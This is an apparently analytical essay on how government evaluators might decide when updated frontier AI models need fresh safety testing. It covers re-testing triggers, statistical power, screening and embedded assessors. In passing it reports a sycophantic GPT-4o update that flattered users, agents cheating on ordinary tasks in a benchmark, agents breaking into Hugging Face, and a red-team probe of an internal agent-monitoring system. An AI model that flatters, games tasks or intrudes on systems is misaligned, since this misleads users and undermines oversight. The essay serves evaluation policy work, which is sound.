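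Two teams should also find more flaws than one. If each had a 60% chance of spotting a particular flaw, and their chances were independent, at least one would spot it 84% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because AISI and CAISI have worked together and probably share some blind spots. They can also divide the work, as they did with OpenAI's products in 2025. Excluding AISI would be a particular loss for tests outside hacking, because the American order covers only hacking and CAISI has far less money than AISI. The loss might be smaller for hacking, because the NSA has great expertise of its own.

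A short head start would address most of the American concern. American testers could have the model to themselves for the first week of a 30-day window, and AISI could join them for the remaining 23 days, which is enough time for its automated tests and some expert work. If the first week revealed something alarming, officials could ask for more time, but they would have to give a reason for each model instead of applying a blanket policy.

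Developers could also add a clause to their agreements with AISI that applies when another government asks them to delay AISI's access to a model. The developer would tell AISI the same day, give a date when it expects to provide the model, and keep a minimum number of testing days before launch if the law allows. The clause would not guarantee access, because a British agreement can't override American export controls. But with such a clause, AISI would at least have been told that Mythos 5.1 was not coming, and ministers might have had time to object before the launch.

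## When an updated model needs fresh testing

A developer can change a model the day after a government evaluator finishes testing it. In February 2024, developers wanted to know whether they would have to repeat the whole process for each minor update. Neither AISI nor CAISI has since published a rule on this. OpenAI has asked Congress for clear thresholds, while the White House has kept its review framework private. Companies and legislators have written their own re-testing triggers, which specify which model changes, or how much elapsed time, require a new assessment. Most of these apply to developers' own assessments, but a government evaluator could adopt similar ones.

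### What can change after a test

Five kinds of change can make an earlier result misleading:

- Further training can raise a model's abilities, and it can also make the model more or less willing to refuse. A developer that trains a model on more computer code to please programmers may improve its hacking along the way.
- The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The developer can rewrite it in minutes, without any training, and the model may then refuse different requests or take more initiative as an agent.
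- Tools let a model act as well as write. A model that could only describe an attack during the test might carry it out once it can run code or reach the internet.
- Safeguards can become weaker as well as stronger. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests, and the developer loosens it because it also blocks chemistry teachers. If it now stops 97%, three times as many harmful requests get through.
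- The running budget is the computing power, time or number of attempts that a model gets for a task. A model that completes a hacking task in one attempt out of five will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time, although the model itself is the same.

These changes don't all call for the same tests. If the developer strengthens a safeguard such as a filter, the evaluator should attack it again but doesn't need to repeat the full evaluation, because capability results from runs with the filter off are still valid. Further training is harder to deal with because it can affect almost any result.

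The evaluator often can't tell when a model has changed. A new model name is public, but a developer can change a system prompt or a filter without telling anyone. Any re-testing trigger based on changes to the model therefore depends on the developer reporting them, perhaps in a confidential monthly log.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and by OpenAI's account it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

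*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May, explains what went wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI had combined several changes in one update, including fresher data and a new reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check.

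OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

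This shows that a developer can badly misjudge how much an update will matter, which is a problem for any rule that relies on the developer to decide which updates are significant. It doesn't show that a small update can make a harmless model good at hacking. Re-testing might not have helped much, because AISI's cyber and biology tests don't measure flattery and would probably have shown nothing unusual. AISI's research on how models influence people is more relevant.

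### Computing power and elapsed time

Until February 2026 Anthropic had one of the most exact rules in the industry. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. It could qualify in either of two ways:

- Its performance on automated tests in risky subjects had risen by the equivalent of "4x or more in Effective Compute", a measure that treats better training methods as if they were extra computing power.
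- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated" since the last assessment. Anthropic counted this in calendar time because it had no way to measure the effect of such improvements more precisely.

The company's responsible scaling officer could also order an assessment at their discretion. A model that fell below the standard needed no further testing.

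Engineers could plan for this rule, and small gains could still add up and trigger it, because each model was compared with the last fully assessed one. But a fourfold increase is a very high threshold. The GPT-4o update would almost certainly have fallen far short of it, as would a change to a filter or a system prompt. Only the six-month limit would have triggered testing in those cases, possibly months late.

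Anthropic first set the interval at three months. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its log of policy changes that one round of evaluations finished three days late because its teams were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This was reasonable, but a model can change more in a longer interval. If performance doubles every eight months, as AISI has found in some areas, it rises by about 30% in three months and 68% in six.

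The original policy also mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a safety margin for growth between tests. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. A fixed interval between tests is safe only if the developer has some idea of how far a model can improve in that time, and Anthropic was relying on rough predictions.

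Few other companies were as specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Anthropic set both a time and a compute trigger. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft committed to re-evaluating models at least every six months, partly to take account of fine-tuning and new tools. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on evaluation frequency because they had not committed to a regular schedule.

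These scores describe written promises, so a company with a low score may still test its models often. Several frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since they were scored. But an outside evaluator can't hold a company to a schedule it never published. Stelling and colleagues also found that ten of the twelve hardly tracked changes outside the company, such as attackers' growing skill or the falling cost of getting more out of a model. A time limit is most useful for catching these changes, because it applies even when the developer has done nothing.

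### Measured capability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the compute-and-time rule with a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released to the public, and Anthropic may analyse similar models together. If, between reports, it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, it also publishes a separate analysis of that model.

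This is closer to what matters than computing power is, because people worry about what a model can do. But the policy gives no figure for "significantly", and Anthropic makes the judgement itself.

The comparison has also changed. In February a new model had to be significantly more capable than those in the most recent Risk Report. By July Anthropic was comparing it with all the models whose relevant risks it had analysed publicly, including in a system card. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, so the standard could rise with every new model. Five models in a row might each improve by 8%, too little to count as significant, and the fifth would be 47% more capable than the model before the series. The next Risk Report would cover it, but perhaps months after launch. The older rule dealt with this problem better because its comparison stayed fixed between Risk Reports.

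### Substantial modification

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). National Law Review reports that the law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This is ten times the European threshold.

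Legislators did not define "substantially modified" in SB 53. The enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough for a new report. A developer that breaks its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so it has a reason to keep its definition loose. A government evaluator that borrowed the phrase without defining it would probably have to argue over its meaning with every developer.

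SB 53 also has a time-based rule. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Neither duty gives an outside evaluator the right to test a model.

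### Whether the case for safety still holds

By contrast, a developer that follows the EU's code of practice gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". Further training, new tools, more computing power at run time, a serious incident or an advance in testing methods could all undermine it.

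The developer must finish a full risk assessment before releasing any deliberate change that triggers an update. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this regular update if the model hasn't changed, if the developer will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed.

A developer can call a model similarly safe to an earlier one for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The model must score no more than negligibly higher than the earlier one on light benchmarks. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as in tools or safeguards, that could increase the risk. This category would suit a cheaper, smaller version of a model that has already had a full assessment.

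The benchmark condition can fail when a test is too easy. If the old and new models both answer 98% of the questions correctly, the scores can't show whether the new model is much better at harder work. The benchmarks need to include tasks that the earlier model usually failed.

The code covers more kinds of change than the other rules, but it depends on the developer noticing that something is wrong. OpenAI didn't expect its GPT-4o update to cause trouble, so a similar rule might have had no effect until users complained. The table compares how the five rules would probably work in three situations.

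| Trigger | An update like GPT-4o's | Internet access for an existing model | A new jailbreak found by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4x or more in Effective Compute" | No test | No test, unless the automated tests use the internet | No test |
| Six months elapsed | Test when next due | Test when next due | Test when next due |
| "Significantly more capable" | No test | Test if the gain looks large enough | No test |
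| "Substantially modified version" | Depends on the developer's definition | Depends on the developer's definition | No test |
| Justification "materially undermined" | Test only once the developer sees the problem | Test before release, if the change is material | Test, if the jailbreak is serious |

### How many runs it takes to detect a change

A rule that triggers fresh testing when a model's capability changes works only if the evaluator can measure that change. In spring 2026 AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. This apparent doubling of the success rate seems to be a clear reason for fresh testing.

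With only ten attempts each, luck could explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the first version and from about 26% to 88% for the second. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, compares the two directly. If the versions were equally good, the nine successes would split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if this figure is below 5%.

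Ten attempts per checkpoint were too few to tell whether the two were equally capable. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment of this size would give a significant result only about one time in eight. To detect such a difference 80% of the time, the evaluator would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint.

It takes even more runs to show that a model has not improved, which is roughly what the exemption for similarly safe models requires. If two versions both succeed 30% of the time, an evaluator would need about 260 runs of each to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of ten percentage points at the 5% significance level. If a developer runs each version only ten times and finds no significant difference, that is very weak evidence that the new one is similarly safe.

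An evaluator can get more information from each run by giving credit for partial progress. An attack on a simulated network has many steps, and a model that used to stop after the tenth but now regularly reaches the twentieth has clearly improved, even if it never finishes. The AI Security Institute recommended partial points and milestones in 2024, partly because they show how close a model is to a dangerous level. The evaluator can also run the old version many times in advance, so only the new one needs testing under time pressure.

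A trigger also doesn't have to meet a scientific journal's standard of proof, because a false alarm adds a few more days of testing, while a missed improvement could leave a dangerous model on sale without adequate safeguards. The jump from three successes to six proved nothing by itself, but running the test another 30 times or so on each version would have been a sensible response.

### What it would take to test every release

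Anthropic released models on 9 June, 24 July, and 1, 22 and 28 September 2026. If the government had used a full 30-day window before each release, it would have needed 150 days of testing. The first window would have opened on 10 May, 141 days before the last release, so a single team testing one model at a time could not have finished all five on schedule.

The workload would also have been very uneven. For just over two weeks in June, no testing window would have been open, but three would have overlapped in the last days of August.

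This is only an illustration, since the American order sets 30 days as a maximum and some of these models might not have qualified for review. But evaluators also have to deal with several companies at once. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results from the private company Gray Swan, lists five OpenAI and Google releases dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. With 30-day windows, evaluators would have been testing all five at the same time for about three weeks.

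The count also leaves out updates that keep the same name, like the one to GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to that model's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. If an evaluator had to fully test every such update, it would have little time left for new models, and developers would have good reason to leave the voluntary scheme.

### A quick screen for every version

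Testers could instead run a short set of automated tests on every version and start a full evaluation only if the results change by more than an agreed amount. AISI's pilot scheme for new models already works this way, with light tests that can lead to heavier ones. If the short tests took three days and two of Anthropic's five releases had also needed a full 30-day evaluation, the total would have been 75 testing days instead of 150.

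Gray Swan, a private organisation, does something similar at scale. It runs its own private benchmarks on new releases and had published 78 model reports by early December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, while Gemini 4 Neon, which has the same version number and was released six days later, cheated in 8.0%.

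The company's coverage is uneven, with 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. It also tests models after release, whereas a government screen would need access before launch. But its benchmarks include sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch checks did not cover in April 2025.

A screen with many tests will often raise false alarms. If an evaluator ran 17 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would flag a completely unchanged model 58% of the time. The evaluator could repeat any test that raised an alarm and start a full evaluation only if the alarm recurred. The chance of an unnecessary evaluation would then fall to about 4%. Repeating the tests might add a day or two.

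Changes that the screen misses are harder to deal with. The AI Security Institute regarded how far light tests can replace heavier ones, and where they give false reassurance, as an open scientific question. The evaluator could check this by fully testing a few randomly chosen versions that had passed the screen. If the full tests often found changes the screen had missed, the screen would need improving.

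The choice of which earlier version to compare against is equally important. Suppose the agreement requires a full test when the success rate rises by more than ten percentage points, and five successive updates each add four. If the evaluator compares each version with the one before, it will never start a full test, although the success rate has risen by 20 points. If it compares each version with the last one it tested fully, the third update will exceed the limit, with a total rise of 12 points.

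The AI Security Institute also considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy" model, an earlier version similar enough to the one the developer will release. A screen would then check that the final version still resembled the proxy. The institute had no precise definition of similarity in 2024, but an agreed list of tests and limits would provide a rough, usable one.

### Changes approved in advance

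The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. The manufacturer of a program that reads X-rays may want to retrain it as more images become available, and the FDA doesn't want to review every new version from the beginning. In December 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

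Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. It sets out how it will develop and test each one, including the results a new version must achieve before release. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. For the X-ray program, the plan might allow retraining on images from more hospitals, provided the new version finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test images. If a version fails that test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

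A developer and a government evaluator could write a similar plan for a frontier model. They might agree that the developer can strengthen a filter, block a newly discovered jailbreak or correct errors in the system prompt without a new evaluation, as long as the model still passes a fixed set of tests. Changes such as adding internet access, allowing customer fine-tuning, weakening a filter or greatly increasing the running budget would need a new evaluation.

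Such a plan would be especially useful for urgent repairs. OpenAI fixed the faults that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. If every change to a safeguard required a full re-test, a developer might leave users exposed to a known fault for weeks or save up several fixes for one review. With advance approval, the developer could fix the fault immediately and have the evaluator check the fix afterwards.

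The comparison with medical devices has limits. A program that reads X-rays has one intended use, and its accuracy is fairly easy to measure, whereas the developer of a frontier model often can't predict what further training will do. The FDA also has the legal power to keep a device off the market, while AISI doesn't certify models as safe. A plan between AISI and a developer could do no more than list the changes for which AISI wouldn't ask for more testing.

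Changes can also cause problems in combination. OpenAI thought each part of the GPT-4o update was beneficial, and the trouble seems to have come from combining them. The fixed tests should therefore cover the whole updated model and include some tests of general behaviour, even if the developer has changed only one component. For broad further training, a screen is probably better than advance approval, because nobody can describe its effects beforehand.

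### Assessors inside the company

Evaluators could also follow a model's development continuously from inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators similar access to internal systems, staff and documents as the developer's own risk assessors have. They would normally work in the company's offices and publish a detailed report at least every three months. A serious incident or a material change would lead to a targeted investigation.

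An assessor who can read internal messages and test results may learn of a planned update weeks before launch, and can ask the engineers what they expect it to do. The assessor can then recommend a full evaluation, a few extra tests or no further testing.

There have been two trials so far. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't run the model involved or look directly at some of the relevant data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

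Neither trial tested whether embedded assessors can judge which updates need fresh testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* is mainly about how companies use AI internally, so applying it to public releases is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have committed to hosting embedded assessors, and Amodei has promised an ongoing arrangement. A permanent team would have time to learn how a company normally develops its models, which visitors can't do in six days.

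The main drawbacks for the developer are the staff time required and the risk that outsiders will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident. The proposal suggests supervising assessors, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they can work for a competitor. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspectors.

But an assessor who sees the same engineers every day may become reluctant to hold up their launch. Companies could rotate assessors every year or so, although each new one would need time to learn the systems. Under the proposal, assessors would decide the final wording of public reports and the developer could remove only sensitive information, which would make it harder to hide an unwelcome finding.

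Embedded assessors also can't replace AISI or CAISI, because they will usually lack the classified knowledge needed for some national security tests, and a small team can't carry out every evaluation. But they could tell the government evaluator when a change deserves attention, if the developer agrees to this in advance. Before the GPT-4o update, an assessor at OpenAI might have heard that expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and could have asked for a test of sycophancy. For this to help, OpenAI would have had to take the assessor's warning more seriously than it took the same concern from its own testers.
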